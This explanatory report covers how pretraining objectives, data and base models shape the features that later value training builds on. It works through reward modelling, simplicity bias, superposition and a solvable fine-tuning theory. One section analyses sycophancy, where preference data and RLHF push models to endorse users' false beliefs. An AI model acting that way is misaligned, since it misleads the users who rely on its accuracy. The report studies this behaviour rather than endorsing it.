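# How pretraining objectives shape the features that value learning builds on

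## What does it mean for values to be learned on top of pretrained features?

Value learning means training a model to act on, or judge by, what people want. Developers of language models first train a neural network to predict enormous amounts of text, then train it on examples of good answers or on people's choices between answers. By the time this second stage begins, the network already internally represents many properties of any passage, such as its language and tone. Researchers call these represented properties features. The later training starts from these features rather than from a blank network, so the same human feedback could teach two models different things if their features differ.

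### The training stages

Pretraining comes first and usually takes longest. A developer chooses a body of text and a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts that text, and training adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce the loss. The usual task is next-token prediction, in which the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might follow. Many developers then add midtraining, which continues the same task on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of documents. The result is the base model, which continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", extending the pattern.

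Supervised fine-tuning teaches this text-continuing model to answer by having it imitate example replies. Lambert points out that the loss is the same as in pretraining. Only the text is new, and the developer leaves the user's question out of the loss so that the model learns to produce replies rather than questions.

Reward modelling does change the loss. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the answer they chose a higher score. Developers usually build the reward model from the previous stage's instruction-tuned model, adding a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number. In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely while penalising the language model for drifting too far from its starting point. A popular shortcut,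 direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Base training is much larger than the training that follows it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then midtrained on 100 billion. For the larger model, base training took about 47 days and everything after it about nine. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the Olmo 3 recipe for the later stages and reports that they use 2.1 million example replies and 150 thousand preference pairs. But Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning took about 5% of total compute for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and expects that share to keep growing. Lambert thinks the idea that later training only draws out what the base model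 already contains will probably hold just for recipes that use little of it.

### What the losses measure

For a text of N tokens, the next-token loss is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all tokens before i)

The actual next token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half and 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred, so a confident wrong prediction raises the sum a lot.

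Masked prediction, the objective behind Google's BERT, hides some of the tokens and has the model fill them in from both sides:

loss = −(1/number hidden) × Σ log p(hidden token | the text with the gaps)

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a masked objective in which the share of the text that is hidden varies at random from none to all, and the loss averages over these amounts. In the sentence "The critic praised the film because she owed the director a favour," a next-token model predicts "praised" from "The critic" alone, while a masked model can also use the later words about the favour. In an idealised setting, *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) reduces the whole difference between the two objectives to the context available to each prediction. Image models are trained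 on other objectives, such as naming the object in a photograph or giving two crops of one picture similar internal representations.

None of these losses refers to honesty or kindness, but a feature for either can still form as a by-product of reducing the loss. For example, a model that tracks whether a character is lying will predict the character's next line better.

The loss for human comparisons comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices. It turns a difference between two scores r into a probability:

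P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that people choose the one they did is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. Adding a hundred to every score doesn't change either number, because both depend only on the difference between the scores. The loss also has no term for why people chose as they did.

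### Features, probes and superposition

A language model processes a prompt in several dozen layers. Each layer computes an internal state for every position in the prompt, and the state at one position can draw on those at earlier positions (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). Each state is a long list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, often as a direction in this space. The further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

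In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the state as a sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. They concede that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, but tentatively define it as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron.

Researchers train a linear probe to find out whether a model represents some property. They collect inputs with and without the property, record the model's internal states as numbers, and fit a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of those numbers with a threshold. The property's extractability is how easily such a classifier succeeds. Madsen and colleagues stress that the model may not use the information a probe decodes, and they cite work in which probes scored well even on randomised representations.

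A network can have more features to represent than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all five features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. Representing more features than there are dimensions, by letting their directions overlap, is called superposition. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so switching on one feature at full strength also registers as 0.31 of each neighbour. This interference does little harm because rare features seldom occur together.

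Real models have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for an enormous number of almost perpendicular directions, so unrelated concepts need hardly interfere with one another. Related concepts may still overlap. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in stretches of Wikipedia text. Words that tend to occur together received overlapping directions, so that "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". The effect was strongest when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. The network only reconstructs word lists, which is far less than a language model does, but its clusters and circles resemble ones that other researchers had found in real language models.

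### Accurate or agreeable?

Suppose a user writes, "Botanically speaking, a tomato is a fruit, isn't it?" One answer says yes and explains why, the other says no, and a rater picks the first. The chosen answer is accurate and also agrees with the user. If every comparison in the dataset has this form, the data are ambiguous, because accuracy (the intended concept) and agreement with the user (a rival concept) explain all the choices equally well. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) uses "ambiguous" in the same sense for training sentences that fit two grammatical rules at once.

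Suppose the reward is a × (accurate) + b × (agreeable), where each property counts as 1 or 0. The chosen answer in the tomato comparison leads by a + b, and the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on that lead. A reward model with a = 2 and b = 0 rewards only accuracy, and one with a = 0 and b = 2 rewards only agreement, but both have a loss of 0.13, so this comparison can't distinguish them. If the user instead asserts that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the accurate answer has to contradict the user, and its lead becomes a − b, which is +2 for the first model and −2 for the second. Such a comparison is a distinguishing example. If the data contain none, the outcome depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer one solution among several that fit.

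Real preference data are less clear-cut than the tomato case. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded answers in three human datasets for how far they endorsed the user's claim. The share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworker dataset, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Ties in agreeableness were the most common result in all three datasets, and the gap was often largest where the user was right. So raters' supposed taste for flattery explains less than people often assume. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that such data may still teach a general link between agreement and reward, which would be the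 same problem as in the tomato case on a larger scale.

Some of the data clearly distinguish the two concepts but favour the wrong one, a problem that better pretrained features would not fix. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preferred answers in Chatbot Arena leaned towards agreement by 23.4 points.

A reward for agreement then becomes conduct through reinforcement learning. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the size of the effect, sycophancy being the habit of endorsing a user's false belief. Under light optimisation, the change in how often the model endorses the belief is roughly

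β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

Here β is the strength of optimisation and p is the probability that the model agreed before this stage began. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a model that agreed half the time and about 0.01 for one that agreed 1% of the time. The same flawed reward therefore moves the first model about 25 times as far, so the effect of this stage depends on the model's earlier behaviour as well as on the reward.

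### Missing, hard to use, or tangled

The layer that produces the reward computes a weighted sum of the final internal state, as a probe does. If developers froze the rest of the network, learning a reward from comparisons would mean fitting another probe to the existing features. They normally train the rest of the network too, so the features can change. The claim that pretraining limits value learning can therefore mean three things, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

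The pretrained features may not include the intended concept. In the two-dimensional network with dense features, three of the five properties had no direction, so no weighted sum could have recovered them. Fine-tuning would have to build the concept or rely on some represented property that happens to track the raters' choices. It is hard to show that a concept is missing, because a linear probe can fail even when the concept is represented. Prieto and colleagues define a "non-linear" form of superposition, in which some decoder recovers a feature almost completely but no linear decoder can.

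**The concept is present but harder to use than a rival.** Laubrock tested six openly available base models on whether statements were true, including negated ones. Linear probes decoded truth at or near ceiling in every model, yet several base models' answers did not reflect it until later training fixed this. Another experiment is closer to the worry about rivals. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human-written and AI-written news to a model's fine-tuning data, which improved its judgements of who wrote newspaper and textbook passages. Its judgements of chat messages, however, were inverted and matched a probe that Laubrock had trained on news texts in the base model. The correct labels had tied the model's answer to an existing direction whose meaning reverses in chat. This experiment tested authorship rather than values, but the failure is the kind the claim predicts.

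**The concept overlaps with others.** When features share directions, changing one disturbs the rest. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) treats this as inevitable. If warmth and flattery were neighbours in the pentagon, every unit of reward for warmth would also bring 0.31 units for flattery. Concepts that often appear together in text are the most likely to overlap, as in the result on "December" and "Christmas", and they are often the ones that a value has to distinguish. This makes the problem more troubling than the abundance of nearly perpendicular directions would suggest.

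Distinguishing examples should work well when the intended concept has an easier rival, since they penalise reliance on the rival. If the concept is missing, they may do little unless there are enough of them to build it. If concepts are tangled, the examples can correct one overlap while disturbing another.

### Objective, data or base model?

If two models with different pretraining learn different values from identical feedback, the cause could be the pretraining objective, the pretraining text or some other difference between the base models, such as their size, architecture or initial random weights. A developer who wants to fix the problem needs to know whether to change the loss, change the corpus or start from another model.

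Comparing models that differ in several ways at once can't show which difference shaped their values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) compares two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data but built on different language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. As the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest and the Llama version variants of "Freedom". This difference came from the base models. Both predict text from left to right, so a contrast between next-token and masked prediction can't explain it. The cause could be the companies' corpora or any other difference in how they built the models. *Alignment Pretraining*, by contrast, attributes later good and bad conduct to how the pretraining text discusses AI.

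It takes care to isolate the effect of the pretraining objective. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares a next-token model and a masked one trained with the same data, number of steps, batch size, dimensions, optimiser and hardware. The next-token model still converged faster and began to overfit earlier, so after equal numbers of steps the two were at different points in their learning. Comparing their features at that stage would partly measure this difference in timing. Features can also differ by chance. Madsen and colleagues point out that models with identical performance can differ arbitrarily in their internal workings, so one training run per objective is too few.

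Training in stages also makes it harder to separate the effects of the objective from those of the data. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked reasoning into Olmo 3's midtraining to prepare the model for later training. A feature that a researcher finds in that base model may come more from those documents than from ordinary web text, even though the loss was next-token prediction throughout.

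## Why would fine-tuning favour the features that pretraining made easy?

Simplicity bias is the best-known inductive bias that can determine which of two concepts a network learns when both fit the data equally well. It is the tendency of gradient descent to find the simpler rule. Pretraining changes which rules are simple. A concept that an untrained network would need many examples to learn may already be a single direction in a pretrained network, and fine-tuning can then use it by adjusting a few weights. This argument is informal, but researchers have worked out the mathematics exactly for a simplified network.

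### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made images by joining a handwritten digit to a colour photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with photographs of cars, and the other paired the digit 1 with photographs of trucks. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart, and a network that saw only the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy. But every network trained on the joined images relied on the digit alone. Replacing the photographs at random left the networks' outputs essentially unchanged.

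Shah and colleagues also built artificial data in which they could define simplicity exactly, as the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. Networks relied on one feature with a straight boundary and ignored 249 features with more complicated boundaries. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks reached 100% accuracy on the complicated features with the same number of examples, so they had been able to learn them before.

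It is less clear what "simple" means outside such artificial data. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several conflicting definitions of a simple function, such as one that varies slowly or one that has few linear regions. *Position* (2026) describes how language models' predictions follow the frequencies of single words very early in training, and how the models learn word pairs early too. It also raises the possibility that networks just learn the most common patterns, and that these happen to be simple.

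*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) draws a more useful distinction for fine-tuning, between a feature's predictivity and its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. In one test, the colours of a circle and a square both indicated an image's class, and a network relied too heavily on the larger shape's colour even when it was the less reliable guide. Of the two properties, availability is the one that pretraining can change, and it is close to what this report calls extractability.

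### What pretraining does to simplicity

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. Each candidate rule has a total cost:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + number of examples × bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained

With little data, the first term (the number of bits needed to describe the rule) dominates, and the simple rule has the shorter total description. With enough data, a more complicated but more accurate rule has the shorter total. If it takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves a tenth of a bit per example, its total becomes shorter after 10,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured digits, where colour was the simple cue and shape the reliable one, and also ran a version in which shape competed with a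 complicated watermark. The dataset sizes at which networks switched cues closely matched the predictions, with a correlation of 0.976.

They suggest that pretraining lowers the first term, because the network's weights already contain part of the rule. If pretraining cut the gap in the example from 1,000 bits to 100, the network would switch after 1,000 examples. They did not test this, as their networks started from random weights. By the same arithmetic, ambiguous data are a special problem, because if both rules predict every label equally well, the complicated one saves no bits per example and the network never switches to it, however many examples a developer collects.

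There is some direct evidence that pretraining makes certain things slower to learn. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pretrained small image classifiers on data with common and rare classes, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The more uneven the pretraining data, the more steps the classifiers needed to master the rare classes. This is an effect of the data, since the pretraining loss stayed the same.

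### A network that can be solved exactly

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses a diagonal linear network, whose output is a weighted sum of its input features. Unlike in ordinary linear regression, each weight is the product of two trainable numbers, a first-layer weight w and a readout weight v. (The full network has a second pair for each feature to handle negative weights.) The size of each number affects how fast the other changes, so the network learns to use a feature faster when its w is large. Pretraining can therefore influence fine-tuning through the value of w it leaves for each feature.

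Training has two stages. The network first learns a pretraining task until it has no error. The researchers then keep the first-layer weights, reset every readout weight to the same value, and arrange the pairs so that the output is zero again. Finally the network learns a fine-tuning task, again until it has no error. Three numbers describe the setup:

- The initial scale c is the overall size of the weights before pretraining, w² + v² for each feature.
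- The relative scale λ compares the two layers before pretraining. It equals (w² − v²)/c, so it runs from −1, when all the weight is in the readout, to 1, when it is all in the first layer.
- The readout scale γ is the value to which the researchers reset the readout weights before fine-tuning.

Usually many sets of weights fit the fine-tuning data. Anguita and colleagues prove that, among these, training ends at the set with the smallest total penalty. Nobody adds this penalty to the loss; it describes where gradient descent ends up. For a feature with fine-tuned weight z, the penalty is

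q_k(z) = (√k / 4) × [1 − √(1 + 4z²/k) + (2z/√k) × arcsinh(2z/√k)]

where arcsinh, the inverse hyperbolic sine, grows in a straight line at first and then like a logarithm. When z is small compared with √k, the penalty is roughly z²/(2√k), so a feature with a large k is cheap to use. When z is large, the penalty rises almost in a straight line.

Each feature has its own k, and this is where pretraining comes in. If the feature's weight at the end of pretraining was b, then

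k = [2c(1 + λ) × (1 + √(1 + (b/c)²)) + γ²]²

A larger pretrained weight gives a larger k, which makes the feature easier for fine-tuning to use. A large c weakens this effect, because b then matters little by comparison. A large γ also weakens it, because it adds the same amount to every feature's √k. The relative scale λ determines how what the network learned in pretraining is split between the first layer, which is kept, and the readout, which is reset.

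### Two features that always occur together

This example applies the theorem to a case that is not in the paper. Suppose two features, A and B, occur together in every fine-tuning example, each with strength 1, and the correct output is always 1. The network fits these data perfectly whenever its weights on A and B sum to 1, so it could use only A, only B, or any such mixture. Pretraining used A, with a weight of 1, and did not use B.

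At the smallest total penalty, moving a little weight from one feature to the other makes no difference, so the two penalties must have the same slope. The slope of q_k at z is ½ arcsinh(2z/√k). Setting the slopes equal gives

z_A / √k_A = z_B / √k_B

so the weights split in proportion to the square roots of k. Take c = 0.001 with λ and γ both zero. For A, √k is 0.002 × (1 + √(1 + 1,000²)), or about 2.002. For B, b is zero and √k is 0.002 × 2 = 0.004. A's share is 2.002/2.006, or 99.8%. The same steps give the other rows of this table, all with λ = 0:

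| c | γ | √k for A | √k for B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 2.002 | 0.004 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 4.828 | 4 | 54.7% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 3.002 | 1.004 | 74.9% |

The last row uses the formula as printed in the theorem, which seems to be missing a factor of two. The proof in the paper's appendix gives 2γ² instead of γ², as does an earlier version of the theory in Lippl and Lindsey's *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023). With 2γ², A's share in the last row would be 66.6%. The first two rows would stay the same because γ is zero in both.

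A dominates in the first row because its first-layer weight is much larger when fine-tuning starts, at about 1 compared with about 0.045 for B. Both readout weights start at zero and grow at a rate proportional to the corresponding first-layer weight, so A's contribution to the output initially grows about 500 times as fast as B's. B's contribution has hardly changed by the time the error vanishes. With c = 1, every first-layer weight was already large before pretraining, so A's initial advantage is small.

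With c = 0.001 and a pretrained weight of 0.1 instead of 1, A would still get 98%. But if pretraining had used both features, and B's pretrained weight were half of A's, A would get only about two thirds. A language model may be closer to this second case, since it probably represents both accuracy and agreement with the user to some degree. The theory would then predict a mixture of the two concepts, weighted towards the one that pretraining used more.

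### A bias or a bound?

If we add one noise-free fine-tuning example that contains B alone and has a correct output of 1, B's weight must be 1. The two weights still have to sum to 1, so A's must be 0. If the correct output for B alone were 0, B's weight would be 0 and A's would be 1. In either case only one pair of weights fits the examples, so neither the penalty nor pretraining affects the result, and all three rows of the table give the same answer. A million more examples of A and B together would not have had this effect, because each would only have required again that the weights sum to 1.

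Pretraining biases which features fine-tuning uses by default, but data can correct that bias. In the first row, a weight of 1 on B adds a penalty of 2.95, about 13 times the 0.23 for the same weight on A. The network will still use B if nothing else fits the data.

A bound is a limit that no amount of data can remove. Suppose the correct output is 1 when A or B occurs alone and 0 when they occur together. The first two cases require both weights to be 1, and the third requires them to sum to 0. No weights meet all three requirements, so the network can't learn the rule however many examples it sees. It would need a third feature for "A and B together". Deeper networks can build new features, so this example doesn't settle whether feedback can teach a language model a concept it lacks.

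A strong enough bias can limit what fine-tuning is able to learn. If B's first-layer and readout weights both start at exactly zero, their gradients are also zero, so B never changes, whatever the data. If the weights start very close to zero, B will eventually learn, but perhaps not within a practical amount of training.

One clean example is enough here only because the network trains until it has no error and has no other way to fit the data. Larger networks can memorise exceptions. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues gave networks a simple feature that was right 95% of the time and several complicated features that were always right, so the training data contained plenty of examples that distinguished them. The networks still relied entirely on the simple feature. They got between 98% and 99.9% of the training data right but only about 95% of new cases, presumably because they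 had memorised many of the exceptions. This is the most serious objection to the idea that a few distinguishing examples will fix simplicity bias. The examples have to be numerous or varied enough that learning the intended concept is easier than memorising them.

### Four ways to fine-tune

Anguita and colleagues study how strongly fine-tuning favours features from pretraining and how strongly it favours solutions that use only a few features. The second preference distinguishes what researchers call lazy and rich learning. In lazy learning, the network's features stay almost fixed and training only reweights them, usually spreading the weight over many. In rich learning, the features themselves change, and the network comes to rely on a few.

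| Regime | Penalty | Settings | Fine-tuning task it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, ignores pretraining | Sum of the weights' sizes | λ near −1, γ near 0 | A few features that pretraining did not use |
| Lazy, depends on pretraining | Sum of squared weights, each divided by the size of the pretrained weight | c near 0, λ near 1 | The same features as pretraining |
| Lazy, ignores pretraining | Sum of squared weights | Large c or large γ | None of the three that the paper compares |
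| Rich, depends on pretraining | Between the first two | Small c and γ, intermediate λ | A small subset of the pretrained features |

The last regime, which Lippl and Lindsey had earlier called nested feature selection, seems ideal for value learning, where a developer wants the model to pick a few relevant concepts from the many it learned in pretraining. But the bias toward using few features and the bias toward reusing pretrained features can't both be at full strength. For a weight of 1 on feature A, with c = 0.001 and γ = 0, moving λ from 0 to −0.99 takes the penalty most of the way from squared weights to plain weights, which favours using few features. It also cuts the penalty's dependence on pretraining to about a quarter of its original size.

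In the example above, λ made no difference when γ was zero, because it multiplied both square roots equally. It does matter when the features are not equally strong. Suppose B is twice as strong as A in the fine-tuning inputs, so that z_A + 2z_B must equal 1. With c = 0.001 and both λ and γ at zero, A still supplies 98.9% of the output. At λ = −0.99 it supplies 66%. As λ approaches −1, B's share approaches 100%, because a weight of 0.5 on B produces the same output as a weight of 1 on A. Two networks could therefore learn the same pretraining task perfectly, from the same data and with the same loss, and still generalise differently after identical fine-tuning. That difference would come from the base model, one of the three causes this report distinguishes.

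Anguita and colleagues also derive how many fine-tuning examples each regime needs. They use a technique from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, but simulations matched its predictions. They find that λ hardly matters if the network has seen too little pretraining data to learn the first task well, because fine-tuning then has little to reuse.

### Tests on deeper networks

The researchers then tested for the same effects in ResNet-18, a standard image network. They pretrained it to recognise 98 of the 100 classes in a collection of small photographs, fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart, and repeated this with different random splits. To imitate a negative λ, they shrank the initial weights of all but the last part of the network. This improved accuracy after fine-tuning, although not all the settings ranked in the predicted order. Larger initial weights throughout the network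 reduced accuracy, as the theory predicts for a large c. Smaller final-layer weights at the start of fine-tuning helped with a moderate number of examples.

As expected, after fine-tuning with smaller weights, the last layer's states varied along fewer directions than before, nearly all of which it had already used after pretraining. So fine-tuning seems to have selected from the existing features. Shrinking the early layers' weights also helped with another optimiser, with a 60/40 split of the classes, and when the fine-tuning task was to recognise house numbers.

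For Transformers, the architecture behind language models, the evidence is more limited. Anguita and colleagues trained a Transformer with one hidden layer on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. Pretraining covered addition and multiplication with three moduli (33, 145 and 194). Fine-tuning covered one operation, described in the paper as addition in one place and multiplication in another. It used nine moduli, of which three were those used in pretraining, three shared prime factors with them and three did not. Smaller initial weights in the first layer generally led to fewer errors, and the tasks with only new prime factors were noticeably harder. Lippl and Lindsey found in their earlier image experiments that Transformers selected among pretrained features without rescaling, whereas ResNets did so only after rescaling,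 a difference their theory does not explain.

These experiments all measure how accurately a network learns a new task. They support the account of when networks reuse features, but none of them gives a network two pretrained features that fit the fine-tuning data equally well and checks which one it uses. The prediction that matters most for value learning is that the network will use the more heavily pretrained feature in such a case. Researchers have tested this in separate experiments on language models.

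### How far does this apply to language models?

The lazy regime that depends on pretraining would be a reasonable first description of fine-tuning if fine-tuning barely changed a language model's features. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on several public models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters by comparing each fine-tuned model with a linear approximation, which assumes that each output changes in proportion to the change in the weights. They measured the gap between the two sets of predictions as a KL divergence, which is zero when they agree exactly. After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, the gap was between 0.04 and 0.125. After supervised fine-tuning, it was 12.7 in one model and 17.9 in another. The internal features also changed much less in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning.

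The theory may therefore describe reinforcement learning better than supervised fine-tuning, which is a problem because developers often use both. The comparison is also uneven, since the public models differed in their data as well as their training method. Even for reinforcement learning, the linear approximation began to break down when Nguyen and colleagues kept training a model on problems that were hard for it. The model solved more problems that it had previously been unable to solve, but got worse at easy ones.

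Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* that penalizing movement of the weights away from their pretrained values keeps fine-tuning close to its linear approximation. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always stay close to it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a similar drift penalty, though it applies to the model's outputs rather than its weights. Light preference training is therefore probably closer than long supervised training to the lazy regime, where the linear approximation holds.

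The theory leaves out some aspects of language models. In a diagonal network every feature has its own input and its own weights, so features can't overlap as they do in superposition. Resetting the readout resembles giving a reward model a new output layer, but a chat model keeps its old one. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent in very small steps. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares this with an idealised version of Muon, a newer optimiser. In a simple linear network, gradient descent learns patterns one by one, strongest first, while the idealised Muon learns them all at the same speed and so loses this kind of simplicity bias. Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks had little bias towards available features and that nonlinear ones had more, so a linear theory may well understate the problem in real models.

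The largest gap in the theory is that both stages use the same squared-error objective. Lippl and Lindsey list different objectives for the two stages as a future extension. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether next-token or masked prediction better prepares a network to learn values. It does suggest that the objective could matter by making a network rely more on some features, which are then easier to use during fine-tuning. Experiments are needed to test whether real objectives differ in this way when the text is the same.

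## Does the training objective change what a language model learns from the same text?

The evidence on this question concerns grammar, word order and the recall of facts. None of these are moral features, so even a clear effect of the objective on them would not show a similar effect on a model's concept of honesty. The cleanest experiment, from 2024, used networks with about 18 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

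### Two rules for forming a question

Ahuja and colleagues trained Transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. For example, "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" should become "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules produce this answer. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. The hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, so applying it requires some knowledge of how the sentence divides into phrases. For "My walrus who doesn't sing does move," however, the hierarchical rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

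The 50,000 question examples in the training set were ambiguous because both rules gave the same answer for every one. Another 50,000 examples asked the network only to copy a statement. These included sentences like the one about the walrus who doesn't sing, so the network had trained on such sentences but never on their question forms. The researchers then tested it on 10,000 sentences for which the rules give different answers. A network would score 0% by following the linear rule and 100% by following the hierarchical rule.

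Four more tasks had a similar design: forming German questions, turning active sentences into passive ones, changing past tense to present, and choosing between the singular and plural forms of a verb. The researchers compared five objectives.

| Objective | What the loss covers | Accuracy where the rules disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | Every token of input and output | 76% on English questions, about 75% on tense, close to 100% on the other three tasks |
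| Prefix language modelling | The output only | At most 60% on English questions; equal to language modelling on German questions and passives at some network depths |
| Sequence-to-sequence | The output only, which a separate decoder produces | Close to language modelling on tense; poor on questions and passives |
| Cloze completion | A few blanked-out verbs | Below 60% on English questions; poor on German ones |
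| Classification | One label per sentence | Below 60% on English questions; poor on German ones and on passives |

Nearly all the networks scored close to 100% on new sentences of the familiar kinds, so the low scores reflect inductive bias rather than a failure to learn the task. The one good sequence-to-sequence result is also doubtful, because a network can do well on the tense task by matching the verb to the first noun in the sentence, without using hierarchical structure. Linear probes recovered words' grammatical categories with 99% accuracy from the language model's final layer, but only 50% from the sequence-to-sequence model.

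### Why the loss on the input matters

The walrus example has 11 tokens of input and 10 of output. The language-modelling loss adds up all 21 prediction errors, and the prefix loss adds up only the last 10. When both networks read from left to right, this is the only difference between them. Leaving the input tokens out of the loss lowered accuracy on English questions from 76% to 60%, the best result among networks of 2 to 16 layers. The 12-layer network reached that 60%, and three of its five training runs generalised perfectly. Including the input in the loss therefore makes a network more likely to learn the hierarchical rule, but isn't necessary for learning it.

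A plausible reason is that a model can copy a sentence from its prompt without using grammar, but needs grammar to predict a new statement word by word. For example, after "My walrus who likes the dogs", the choice between "does" and "do" depends on "walrus", even though "dogs" is closer.

The other comparisons changed more than the loss. The sequence-to-sequence model had a separate encoder and 25 million parameters instead of 18 million. The extra encoder is a less likely explanation, though, because an older type of network, the GRU, also generalised hierarchically on English questions under language modelling but not under the sequence-to-sequence loss. The classifiers had no copying examples, and removing these from the language model's training made it much worse on English questions too. The cloze networks filled in only the positions where an auxiliary could stand, because random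 masking had worked badly even on familiar sentences, so their poor results are weak evidence about BERT's kind of masked pretraining.

### The simplest account of the whole text

The linear rule looks simpler, so simplicity bias would seem to favour it. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a language model instead needs the simplest account of every word in the text, and that hierarchy may be simpler for that larger job. They tested the idea on the verb-agreement task by writing grammars by hand and comparing them with Bayes' rule:

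p(grammar | data) ∝ p(data | grammar) × p(grammar)

The last term is larger for grammars with fewer symbols and rules. Taking logarithms gives the same trade-off as in Marty and colleagues' account of compression, between the length of a rule and the errors it leaves.

With 120 different sentence patterns, the hierarchical grammar was much simpler than the linear one (a log prior of −367 against −619) but fitted the data slightly worse (a log likelihood of −639 against −616). Its total was higher, at −1,006 against −1,235. A Transformer trained on sentences with these patterns almost always chose the hierarchically correct verb.

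The researchers then cut the number of patterns to 12 but kept the loss and the 50,000 training sentences. A crude grammar that lets any type of word follow any other now had the best total, −172, compared with −203 for the hierarchical grammar and −220 for the linear one. The Transformer's accuracy fell to about 50%, so it favored neither rule. Making the text less varied had removed the hierarchical bias, even though the objective stayed the same.

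This account rests on a correlation across two datasets, which doesn't establish that the networks contain anything like these grammars. But it is hard to dispute that the text affects what a model learns. Ahuja and colleagues also cite earlier work in which sequence-to-sequence models acquired a hierarchical bias by pretraining on Wikipedia, or on far less text when it was speech addressed to children. So an objective that fails on a small artificial dataset may do well on a richer one.

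### Both rules in one network

A network that ends up following one rule may still contain the other. Ahuja and colleagues took a language model partway through training, when it applied the hierarchical rule to 30% of the test sentences, and switched off some of its attention heads (the components that move information between positions) without changing any weights. Switching off one set of heads left a subnetwork that always followed the hierarchical rule, while switching off a different set left a linear subnetwork that never followed it but still answered all the familiar sentences correctly. The linear subnetwork appeared after about 6,000 training steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the full network got only 5% of the test sentences right. Both remained for the rest of training.

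This changed when the researchers added 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule explains. The network then generalised perfectly within a few thousand steps, and a search with 128 different settings found no linear subnetwork. Adding examples that only the linear rule explains likewise prevented a hierarchical subnetwork from forming. This is encouraging for value fine-tuning, but these networks were trained on the distinguishing examples from the start, whereas in a pretrained model the rival subnetwork may already have formed.

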